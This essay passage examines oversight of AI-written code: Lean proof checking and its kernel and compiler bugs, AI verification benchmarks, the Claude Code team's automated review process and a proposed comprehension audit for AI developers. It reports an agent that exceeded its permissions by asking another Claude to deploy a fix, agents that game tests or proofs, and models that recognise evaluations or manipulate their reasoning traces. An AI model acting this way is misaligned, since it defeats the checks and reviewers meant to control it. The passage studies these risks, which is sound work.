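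Neither fault contradicts the central theorem, which covers only compressed data from lean-zip's own compressor. Both attacks used a file that somebody else had made, and software that opens files from the internet must routinely handle such files. To rule out the crash in the archive parser, someone would have had to specify that no file, however malformed, can make the program reserve more than a given amount of memory.

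The absence of memory errors in the rest of the code is impressive. The change log for zlib, the C original, records fixes for a possible overflow and for code that could return a pointer to freed memory (*A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*). But much of lean-zip's advantage probably comes from Lean itself, which prevents many such errors even in programs with no theorems. The reported tests also checked mainly for crashes and misuse of memory, so they provide little evidence about whether decompression ever returns the wrong data. The proof is much better evidence on that question than any number of test runs.

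### Errors in the checker

People who rely on a proof also have to trust the kernel. De Moura recommends keeping the kernel small enough to audit completely, and having others write independent kernels to cross-check it.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, but only because of a bug in the kernel that made it possible to prove any statement, true or false. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers as saying they pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), even Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs, could accept a proof that exploited the bug. An independent kernel called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar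 showed that a single proof could exploit both at once.

Another false proof came from the compiler, which translates Lean programs into instructions a computer can run. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function for extracting part of a text. For certain inputs, the function's definition in Lean returned an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Researchers combined the two results to derive a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. The kernel was not at fault, since the proof used a method that relies on the compiler being correct. Lean lists this extra assumption when a user asks what a proof assumes.

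The mismatch also matters for ordinary verified programs. A theorem about lean-zip applies to its Lean definitions, but users run the compiled code, so they rely on the compiler and runtime to carry out those definitions correctly.

These bugs don't make proofs unreliable in general. Researchers went looking for them, and the Lean developers fixed them quickly. A proof is unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident. But coding agents have learned to pass tests without solving the problem, and an agent trying to get a proof accepted might look for a similar shortcut. It might weaken the theorem, add an assumption or exploit the checker, so De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" holds only for a valid proof of a fixed theorem.

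### How often AI can produce verified code

AI has improved rapidly at writing verified software in Lean. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) tested models on 4,006 Lean tasks that each required a program and a proof that the program met a given specification. GPT-5 did best, solving 38% of them.

By October 2026, Amazon Web Services had a system called EasyProver, which runs many copies of the Claude Fable 5 model on different parts of a proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) compares it with earlier results on four collections of verification problems.

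| Benchmark | General-purpose models in earlier studies | EasyProver |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA (189 tasks) | up to 19.6% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri (77 tasks) | up to 18.2% | 100% |
| CLEVER (161 tasks) | up to 23.6% | 79.0% of 143 tasks that still worked |
| NTP4VC (600 tasks) | up to 1.7% | 99.5% |

EasyProver's scores include both statements the system proved and statements it proved false, while the earlier scores include only proofs. This makes little difference for NTP4VC, where nine of EasyProver's 597 results were refutations. The newer model and the larger search both contributed to the improvement, but Ganguly and colleagues did not measure their separate effects.

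They also built a harder test from solutions to programming puzzles. An AI wrote the solutions in Rust, a language common in production software, and a tool translated them into Lean. Proofs about such code must handle details that a mathematical description can ignore, such as numbers too large for the space reserved for them. EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each. It proved 66.7% for easy puzzles and 37.6% for hard ones. Since an AI also wrote the statements, some of the unproved ones may be false.

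All these results depend on a correct specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents examine the human-written specifications in the CLEVER benchmark. Although each problem requires only a single function, the agents found faults in 80 of the 161 specifications, and the benchmark's authors accepted all of these findings.

One common fault was to write "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". The online shop might want to guarantee that if a customer sees a confirmation, the payment company has charged the card exactly once. With "and" in place of "if", the specification would require every customer to see a confirmation, including those whose cards the bank declines, and Lean can't determine which version the shop intended.

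GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved it correct for 72 of the 78 tasks with a sound specification and no other defect. It did the same for 33 of the remaining tasks, most of which had a faulty specification. Attempts to prove the code correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. The agents caught most of the others when they wrote their own specification from the English description and compared it with the task's.

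People with expertise in formal verification got half of these small specifications wrong, which is a strong reason not to rely on the specification alone. AI was good at finding the mistakes, which suggests a remedy. But for another 13 tasks, the agent's specification and the human one were both reasonable readings of the description, and only somebody who knows what the program is for can choose between them.

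### Whether proof removes the need to understand the program

Mathematics offers a good example of relying on a proof without fully understanding it. In 2020, Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a proof that was still in some doubt. Johan Commelin led a team that verified it in Lean and simplified it. The team did this "without fully understanding the proof", according to slides from Lean. If experts can establish a difficult theorem this way, programmers could reasonably verify the internals of a compression library the same way.

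Proof also protects code from mistaken changes by people who don't understand it. If someone tidied the shop's payment function and moved the key's creation inside the retry loop, the proof would fail. A test could provide similar protection, but only for the cases it covers.

Pant describes the resulting division of labour as "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof." How much people must understand then depends on what writing the specification requires. For the shop, a first specification might require that no order leads to more than one charge. A shop that never charges anybody would satisfy this, so the specification also needs the rule about confirmations.

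To prove either rule, someone has to describe the payment company mathematically. If that description assumes that a failed call never charges anyone, Lean will accept a proof that the original retry loop is correct, and customers will still pay twice. If it allows a reply to get lost after the charge, the proof will fail until the loop reuses a key. De Moura argues that proving code correct forces people to state every assumption, whereas tests miss a wrong assumption if they share it with the code. That is an advantage over the shop's tests, which hid the mistake in a stand-in. But the kernel can't check whether the description fits the real payment company, so someone who knows enough to spot errors still has to read it.

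Writing the specification could also expose a gap in the shop's requirements. Suppose the shop adds a third rule, that a customer who sees an error has not paid. Even a loop that uses keys correctly can't guarantee this, because all three replies might get lost after the company has charged the card. The failed proof would show that the shop needs a way to handle payments whose outcome it doesn't know. The person who asked for the retry probably never considered that, and deciding what to tell those customers takes knowledge of the business.

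AI can also help write specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents wrote specifications and proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. Finding bugs is useful even if nobody reads the theorems. But anyone who wants to know what the agents have guaranteed has to read them, and 1,200 theorems could be as hard to absorb as the code. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) accepts that informal expert review won't keep up with AI, but doubts that people can outsource knowing what they want.

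Another approach is to make the specification itself a simple program. De Moura suggests that people and AI write a slow version that is obviously correct, and that the AI then write a fast one and prove the two equivalent. The developers of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, do something similar. They keep a model in Lean and the production code in Rust, and compare the two on about 100 million random inputs every night. This doesn't prove that the Rust code is correct, but people can read the model to learn Cedar's rules, such as that a policy forbidding access always overrides one that permits it.

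For software like zlib, proof can replace most of the reading. The requirement fits in a few lines, the format is a published standard, and the code is much more complicated than what it has to achieve. A shop's checkout is harder to specify, because its requirements depend on banks, customers and laws, and keep changing. When the shop adds refunds, rechecking the old theorems will show whether the new code has broken anything they cover. Someone still has to decide whether a customer who paid partly with a voucher should get cash back, and that person will need the kind of understanding Naur called a theory of the program.

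## The Claude Code team: machines read most changes, people approve the risky ones

Few programs have a specification as short and stable as zlib's. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, changes quickly, and Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Its developers rely on several layers of automated checks and ask for a person's approval mainly when a change looks risky. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes the process and some of its results.

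Unlike StrongDM's AI lab, the team has kept human review, but it wants to use as little of it as it safely can. It aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents. Wang argues that whether a person read the code is an imprecise way to judge risk. The team prefers to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, would catch it.

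### From the first check to release

Most review now happens before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, and shows the output. A second agent then reads the changed lines without seeing the conversation that produced them, so the first agent's reasoning can't sway it.

In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends three kinds of test for agents' work. An end-to-end test simulates a user's actions, such as filling a cart, paying and reaching the confirmation page. A property test checks whether a rule holds across thousands of generated inputs. A differential test runs the old and new versions of a system on the same inputs and compares the results.

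Osmani would choose end-to-end tests first because they are hard for broken code to pass, but one that stopped at the confirmation page would miss the online shop's double charge. A property test suits that fault better, as long as it can simulate a lost reply from the payment company. One of Osmani's example rules is that doing something twice, such as in a retry, should have the same effect as doing it once, and the shop's loop broke that rule.

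Once the author opens a pull request, continuous integration checks the code's style and types, runs the tests on several platforms, and builds and packages the program. Any failure blocks the merge.

Several Claude agents also search the change for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each reported bug, and the system ranks the remaining reports by severity. A separate AI review looks for security weaknesses. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

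Anthropic began offering the bug-finding reviewer to customers in March, and its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) puts the average cost at $15 to $25 per review. Across the company, the share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has grown from 16% to 54%. Anthropic attributes the increase to a rule that agents must write a proof that each finding is valid. The proofs should keep out many false alarms, but neither they nor the increase in comments measures how many bugs the reviewer misses.

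Next, a classifier estimates the risk of the change and requires approval from zero, one or two people. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process, lists billing, the program that updates Claude Code automatically, and the files that control continuous integration. These are sensible choices. A broken updater might be unable to deliver its own repair, and an agent that could freely edit the integration files could weaken the checks on its own work.

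Under these rules, the shop's retry loop would probably reach a person because it deals with payments. A classifier mistake matters more when it puts a risky change in the lowest tier, because that change then merges without any human approval. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary, says that the tier depends on the change and not on who submitted it. It objects that the submitter's familiarity with that part of the system matters too, and that a small change to fragile old code can look safer than it is.

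Approved changes enter a merge queue, which applies each one to the latest version of the code and runs the checks again. This catches changes that work separately but not together, for instance when one renames a function and another still calls it by its old name.

New code usually starts behind a feature flag, a switch that lets developers turn the code on or off without changing the program. Anthropic's employees use the feature first, then customers who have chosen the newest version, and finally those on the stable version. The author and the on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag, merge a fix or revert the change.

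Early use by employees is an unusually good test for Claude Code, because the people who build it also work with it all day. It would be a weaker test for the shop, whose staff might place a few hundred test orders without a reply from the payment company ever getting lost. Osmani (writing as addyo) similarly says of advice on reviewing AI-written code, in *Agentic Code Review*, that a developer with a small side project and a team maintaining a ten-year-old business system share almost no constraints.

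### How the team came to trust its AI reviewer

In March, the AI reviewer only reported bugs, and people decided whether to approve each change. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), recorded in July, Cat Wu says the team took more than six months to reduce human review. People reviewed everything at first, then the team identified files where the AI reviewer was catching every issue and stopped requiring human review for those files. Each critical area still has a code owner, an engineer who must approve any change to it.

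When a merged change causes an incident, the team adds it to the AI reviewer's test cases. Later versions of the reviewer must do at least as well on those cases. The team also runs the same tests on new models before adopting them.

This is a better basis for trust than a general impression that the models are good. But "every issue" only means every issue somebody found. If the AI reviewer and the human reviewer both missed a fault, the comparison would still show perfect agreement. The test cases have a similar limit, because they come from failures the team has already noticed.

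Anthropic estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That would be a real improvement, since the checks in use at the time missed all of those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through.

The company also has people examine a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. Anthropic's account doesn't give the share of these in which people find a serious fault. That figure would be better evidence than the reviewer's score on old incidents. New AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", in which a person must approve their comments, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past them.

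Human approval can also stop an agent from exceeding its authority. An agent that investigates failures at Anthropic had no permission to change code, so after a model upgrade it asked another Claude over Slack to put its fix into production. A required human review stopped the attempt. Anthropic concluded that it should restrict what agents can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on the instructions it gives them.

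### Fewer reverts per change, but possibly more reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of failures may still have grown. This table uses invented figures that closely match the reported changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 100 | 200 |
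| Share reverted | 5% | 3% |
| Number reverted | 5 | 6 |

When merges double, the share reverted has to fall by half to keep the number of reverts constant. If it falls by 40%, the number of reverts rises by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). So if "more than 40 percent" means less than 50, the team reverted more changes at the end of the period than at the beginning.

That could still be a good result, because the team delivered twice as many changes with slightly more reverts. The share of changes reverted matters to someone deciding whether to trust the next change, but customers and the engineer on call have to deal with every failure, so the number of reverts matters more to them.

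The share can also fall without review getting any better. Suppose the first 100 changes in the table are all new features, and the second period has another 100 features and 100 small documentation edits. If the team reverts five features and one documentation edit, it gets the same 3%, even though features fail as often as before. *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026), another anonymous commentary, suggests that the team may have become better at choosing low-risk work for its agents. There is no direct evidence for this, but it would be natural for a team to do.

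Reverts also miss many faults. Some go unnoticed, and when engineers do notice one, they may turn off the flag or merge a correction, neither of which necessarily counts as a revert. The shop, for example, would have fixed its retry loop by adding an idempotency key, so the change that charged customers twice would have counted as a success. Because an agent can write a correction in minutes, a team that uses agents heavily might revert less often even if its code had just as many faults.

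Teams revert some changes for reasons other than faults, such as changing their minds about a feature. A change merged at the end of September has also had less time to fail than one merged in June, so a fair comparison would follow each change for the same number of weeks.

Comparing June with September couldn't show what the new review process achieved, even with a perfect count of faults. Anthropic released several models over those months, including Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and a better model should write better code no matter who reviews it. To isolate the effect of human review, the team could randomly send some low-risk changes to a person, merge the others on automated approval alone, and count the faults later found in each group.

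The reported figures are reasonable evidence against the fear that quality would visibly collapse if people read less of the code. They are much weaker evidence on whether the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a favourable account, because it now sells Claude Ship, a set of agents that review, correct and approve pull requests. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains how other teams can use it.

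### Thirty thousand merges a day

Claude Code has its own repository, but the number of changes has grown much faster in Anthropic's large shared codebase. Anthropic (2026) reports an average of about 2,500 merges a day there in May and more than 30,000 a day as of September. Spending only five minutes on each of 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours, a full day's work for more than 300 reviewers.

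The September figure seems to be for the busiest day, not a typical one. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Anthropic also changed how it counts changes over the summer, when requests in a new in-house review system replaced pull requests. If engineers split their work into smaller pieces in the new system, that would explain some of the growth. But even 17,000 changes a day would be far too many for colleagues to read closely.

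In March, Anthropic named code review as a bottleneck. By October, it was naming the systems that store, build and test its code, because they were designed for the amount of work people can produce. A company that has rebuilt those systems to handle more than ten times as many changes would find it very hard to go back to having people read every change.

### Claude reviewing Claude

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team admits one of its controls is missing. The developer who writes as paddo raises a different objection, that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. These reviewers could share blind spots with the Claude that wrote the code. StrongDM's method has the same risk.

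Anthropic's security team argues that its review agents don't share biases or blind spots, because each has a narrow task and its own context. This is partly convincing. An agent told to look only at permissions will examine them more carefully than one with a broad task, and an agent with a fresh context won't inherit the author's assumptions from the conversation. But separate contexts can't remove a weakness that all the agents acquired in training.

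Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a certain fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If they all miss it for the same reason, the chance stays at 30% however many reviewers the team adds. Real agents probably fall somewhere in between, and a description of the process isn't enough to tell where.

Voting doesn't solve this problem, because the agents vote only on faults that one of them has already reported. Voting removes false alarms but can't find a fault they all missed. If the voters share a misconception, they might even reject a correct report.

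paddo offers some evidence that models make repeatable mistakes. In tests based on real changes from a production codebase, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction in all four of its runs, which Claude Sonnet never did in 80. On another change, models from every company failed. These are a few chosen examples, but they show that running a model again doesn't always give it a fresh chance of success.

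paddo also keeps a log of reviews in which a model from another company examines a change after Claude has reviewed it. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, the log has 51 such reviews. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One of the serious bugs counted a refund twice after a call to Stripe timed out, much like the shop's double charge. Two different models found it independently.

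This is an anecdote about one developer's work, and the numbers are less striking than they look. The 29 reviews found 44 serious bugs, but in only about ten changes, because the second models reviewed some changes repeatedly. Twelve of the reviews were of a single large change. Some of the bugs were in code added after Claude's review, so Claude hadn't missed them. Claude was also working at a medium effort setting. A small AI model compiled the counts, and paddo only spot-checked them. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

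The log also lacks the most important comparison, a second review by Claude. That review might have found many of the same bugs, because any reviewer can miss something once and see it the next time. Claude recognised the bugs when another model pointed them out, so it could at least understand them. Testing paddo's explanation would require giving the same changes to a second Claude and to a different model, with equal effort, and comparing what each found.

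Adding a different model is still sensible, and other developers recommend it too, including Bronsdon (2026) in *My Robot Army*. It costs little more than another review by the same model, and it might catch faults that more Claude reviewers would miss. It doesn't help with unstated requirements, because a model from any company would have to guess them.

### Fifty rounds of review overnight

AI reviewers can also raise too many issues. One Claude Code pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review in one night as agents kept raising and fixing problems. According to InfoQ, the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

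The loop came from the reviewer's ability to find old bugs in code that a change happens to touch. Anthropic had praised this ability in its March announcement, citing a bug in a place where a human reviewer might not have looked. Finding one such bug is valuable, but an old codebase contains many, and each fix adds new code in which the next round can find problems. paddo had a similar experience with a change that handled refunds. Every round found more bugs, many of them real, and some may have come from the previous round's fixes.

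A limit of three rounds saves money and returns the decision to a person. But the review may stop while real faults remain. The author then has to judge whether the design is wrong or the reviewer's objections are trivial, which will be difficult for someone who hasn't read the code.

### A codebase that nobody fully knows

Wang also discusses the second purpose of review, which is to build a shared understanding of the code. The team believes nobody has or needs a complete mental model of Claude Code. Similarly, team member Thariq Shihipar said in July that no one knows every branch of a codebase and that the code may be the only full specification a team has.

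Taken literally, this is hardly controversial. Even Storey doesn't ask any one person to understand everything. The harder question is whether somebody on the team understands each part that could do serious harm. Naur would have doubted that anyone could recover that understanding from the code alone.

The team has several substitutes for reading one another's changes. Claude can explain any part of the program on request. For a complicated change, the author may prepare a document that explains it to reviewers. Engineers also work with Claude in shared Slack channels, where colleagues can watch, join in and learn. Code owners keep detailed knowledge of the most important areas. Under the principle "You land it, you own it", the person who merges a change is responsible for it.

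Working in shared channels is probably the most useful of these for spreading knowledge, because colleagues see why someone wanted a change as well as what changed. It could teach them more than a pull request with a polished description. Explanations from Claude are convenient, but they come from the same model that wrote and reviewed the code. If Claude was wrong about how the payment company behaves, its explanation of the retry loop would probably repeat the mistake.

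Ownership gives people a reason to understand their changes, though they may have done little to make them. Wu says that Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack, lands 65% of the pull requests from Anthropic's product engineers. A team can tell it to watch a channel for bug reports, propose a fix for each one and notify the engineer who last worked on the affected code. That engineer may know the code well at first, but after a year of accepting such fixes may know it mainly through Claude's summaries.

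The agents in Claude Ship also handle some of the reviewers' comments for the author. As Osmani describes it, a command called /ship opens a pull request in the developer's name, reviews it and fixes the problems it classifies as valid. For up to seven days, it then monitors the pull request and deals with failed checks and reviewers' comments. An agent can therefore act on a colleague's objection before the author sees it. This saves the author an interruption, but the author might never have to think about a question the colleague raised, such as one about a lost reply from the payment company.

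Wu's standard in the O'Reilly article is that engineers must for now understand every line. That is hard to reconcile with the July conversation, where Wu said the team was moving towards a world where people don't need to be in the loop, and that Claude already fully reviews some changes to the outer layers of its products. The two positions are compatible if engineers still understand their own changes when no colleague reads them, but the process doesn't check whether they do.

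The team's measurements don't check this either. To track how much human time review takes, the team counts human approvals and comments per pull request and records how long each request waits for a person. It tries to reduce these numbers while watching the rates of reverts and incidents. That makes sense for finding faults, but a comment that teaches the author how payments work adds to the count the team is trying to reduce, just like any other comment. All these figures could keep improving even if the engineers gradually lost their understanding of the code.

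## Comprehension audits: testing whether AI developers can explain their work

The Claude Code team doesn't test whether its engineers can explain the code they are responsible for. Bodkin and colleagues propose such a test for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. In a comprehension audit, independent experts would question the people behind a piece of work, and a team that couldn't explain it would have to stop releasing anything that depends on it. Bodkin and colleagues had not run an audit when they published the proposal in October 2026, and no company has reported a pilot since.

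### Faults that pass into a trained model

Fixing the online shop's retry loop stops the double charges, but fixing a bug in the code that trains an AI model may not undo the bug's effects. Suppose a company trains a model to write code by rewarding it when its code passes a set of tests, and the scoring code counts skipped tests as passes. The model may learn to skip tests. Correcting the scoring code doesn't change what the model has already learned, so the company has to retrain it and check any code it has written for its successor in the meantime.

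Bodkin and colleagues warn that such flaws are costly to fix and may never be found. Testing the finished model is becoming a less dependable safeguard. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them and behave well during the tests. Fortune (2026) reports a related warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Companies check it for misbehaviour, but advanced models can manipulate it and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

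These are good reasons to catch faults before training. Someone who understood the scoring code could have predicted that the model would learn to skip tests. But Selsam's main worry is that training gives models unintended goals. That could happen even if researchers understood every line of the training code, so an audit of their understanding would do little about it.

### Researchers who no longer read the code

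Selsam also writes that people are becoming less able and less willing to take real responsibility for model-driven research. Bodkin and colleagues quote Selsam's admission, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a post by another OpenAI researcher, known as roon. According to roon, researchers have no real choice but to ask one copy of the GPT-6 Astra model to read what another has produced. roon called this change recent and thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

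Anthropic has published similar remarks from its own staff. One employee said they had not written any code for about five months. In another remark, an employee described days when everything breaks and they realise, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this overstates the gain in productivity, but there is still eight times as much code to read.

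These remarks come from a few people, and nobody tested how well they understood their work. Selsam was writing to warn the public, and Anthropic chose which remarks to print. A researcher could stop reading code and still understand an experiment well by planning it closely and questioning the agent that ran it. The remarks are still some evidence, because the speakers were admitting to a weakness and, as Spinellis points out, people more often overestimate their understanding.

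A 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety says that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. If approval requires understanding, as Bodkin and colleagues argue, a company that wants to follow this rule needs to know how much understanding is enough.

### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum that they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least understanding with which a person in a given role can still do all of the following:

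- test an AI's output for errors, instead of accepting it because it sounds right
- reconstruct the reasoning behind the output under time pressure
- recognise when the work has gone beyond safe limits and someone should stop it or call for help.

Being good at one of these doesn't make up for being unable to do another. People below the threshold can still approve an AI's work, which Lin and colleagues call "empty oversight". To meet the threshold, programmers need to know which rules the program must never break, how it can fail and why its designers built it the way they did. They don't need to remember syntax or write code by hand.

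Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. They argue that AI makes up for what people don't know as long as everything goes well, so nobody notices the loss of understanding until something unusual happens. Storey's students, who found around the middle of a semester that they couldn't change their own software, fit this description. But Lin and colleagues offer no measurements to support the claim and no way to calculate the threshold at which oversight collapses. Understanding might equally decline steadily without anyone noticing until something breaks, which would look just as sudden from outside.

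Approving an agent's work also takes more than general knowledge of the subject. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the approver must judge each decision as an expert would, follow a multi-step plan and remember what the agent has already done. Current tools aren't designed to support this.

Lin and colleagues recommend that organisations periodically check people's understanding without AI help and take corrective action when it has declined. Bodkin and colleagues turn this recommendation into a procedure with binding consequences.

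### How an audit would work

Each audit concerns one "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to the way the company trains a model. A contribution may include hundreds of agents' runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, however much of it AI did. Bodkin and colleagues describe roughly this sequence:

1. The auditors, who need expertise comparable to the developers', first learn the company's systems and then follow its work. They choose some contributions at random, and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as the decline in comments per line that Bodkin and colleagues found on GitHub.
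2. They study the code, the results and the records of decisions without telling the team.
3. They notify the team and hold a meeting soon afterwards, before its members have time to learn what they should already have known. The proposal doesn't fix the number of days.
4. In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must also say when they learned something only after finishing the work.
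5. The auditors grade the team's understanding and write a report. The team can appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that an appeal doesn't give the team more time to study.

For each important question, at least one team member must be able to give an answer, but no single person has to know everything. How detailed the answer must be depends on the subject.

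| Depth of understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited | What happens inside the model, root causes of its behaviour |

In the last row, the auditors ask only for what the industry generally knows, because nobody can fully explain how a large model produces its behaviour.

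The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure. The grade can be a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing the gap, if the area is less important or the person who knew the subject has left. For an important system, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the remaining staff two months to learn what that person knew.

After a failed audit, the team must pause development of the contribution, and the company must hold back every system that depends on it, including internal ones. The pause ends when the auditors verify that the team has corrected the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must roll back the affected releases.

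Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional audit, which Claude Fable drafted and they edited. A team has built a program that tries many ways of training a model, scores the results and passes the best version on to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, people reviewed every pull request, and continuous integration found nothing wrong. An auditor asks what happens when a training run stops early, and the team's leader answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished version could win, and nobody knows whether one ever has. The team fails the audit, although its leader had described the overall design well.

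### How many audits would find a failure

Auditors can examine only a small part of a company's work. Let *p* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To reach a chance *d*, the auditors need *n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *p*) audits, rounded up. If *p* is 25% and *d* is 99%, this comes to 16.01, so they need 17 audits.

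| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits every three months would thus almost certainly find at least one failure at a company where a quarter of the work would fail. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits would find no failures 42% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence that all the work would pass.

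The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding at least one failure in 17 audits would drop from 99% to about 90% when *p* is 25%, and they would need 35 audits to get back to 99%.

Random audits are also much less likely to find a particular dangerous failure than to find at least one failure of any kind. Suppose a company completes 1,000 contributions, its staff don't understand 50 of them, and one of those 50 contains a fault that will teach a model to deceive its users. Ninety random audits will almost certainly include at least one of the 50, but they have only a 9% chance of including the dangerous one. For a 99% chance, the auditors would have to examine 990 contributions. They can improve the odds by choosing work that looks risky, as long as the danger is visible beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues designed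 the random audits mainly to detect a widespread loss of understanding, and random sampling is much better suited to that purpose.

The workload seems manageable for a large company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours each. At that rate, 90 audits in three months would occupy about eight people full time.

But 45 hours isn't long enough to read a large contribution. At Fagan's rate, one person would need about six hours to prepare to inspect a single AI-assisted change of average length from the public AI projects, and more than 600 hours for a contribution of 100 such changes. The auditors would have to use AI to navigate the code, which the proposal allows if they understand enough to justify their own conclusions. They would therefore be tempted to rely too much on AI, just like the developers they were examining,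 and the review board would have to watch for this.

AI could also conduct the examination. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a system for students, who may use AI to write a program but must then defend it by typing answers to questions. One AI system grades the code without seeing the examination, and another grades the transcript without direct access to the code. The system assesses whether the student understands the code separately from whether they appear to have written it, so that a nervous student isn't mistaken for an impostor.

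Such a system could make it practical to examine far more of a company's work. However, the fictional team leader's answer about unfinished runs sounded right until somebody looked at the code. A grader that sees only the transcript relies on the examiner to expose such an answer, and an AI examiner might make the same mistaken assumption as the AI that wrote the program.

### Examinations for reactor operators

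Some industries already require people to prove what they know. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear reactor operators, and Bodkin and colleagues cite its examination standards as a model for reporting on human understanding. Applicants take a written examination and an operating test, in which examiners question them about the plant and watch them respond to simulated failures. American pilots must also meet published standards of knowledge and skill.

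These examinations show that a dangerous industry can let people do the work only if they demonstrate that they understand it. But reactors rest on well-understood physics, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, and AI models have no comparable theory. A reactor's design also changes slowly, so examiners can develop good questions over many years. Each comprehension audit would need new questions about work that might be a few weeks old.

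### Cramming, dependent auditors and competition

A team could study its code the night before the meeting, perhaps with an agent's help. Short notice limits this, follow-up questions can expose rehearsed answers, and the auditors look for records showing that the team understood the work when it approved it. But if the meeting doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold until it does, so a team without an urgent release could still accept a short hold to get more time to study.

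Cramming for an audit would still help, because someone who learned last night how the scoring code works can notice today that it counts skipped tests as passes. But it would hide how often the company approves work that nobody understands. People might also study earlier if they expect an audit. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and co-authors, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

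Auditors who depend on a company for income or access have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory external audits in which the company can't choose its auditor, but independent people with enough expertise may be hard to find. Few organisations are qualified to examine the leading AI companies, and they mostly rely on voluntary cooperation. Because there are few such companies, an auditor that offended one could lose a large share of its possible work. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would remove one practical obstacle, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

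Audits could also make scapegoats of people who had little control over the work. Bodkin and colleagues therefore let the team answer collectively, rule out disciplinary action and make a senior executive responsible for correcting a failure. Coworkers would still know which team had stopped a release, and they might resent that team even if retaliation were banned.

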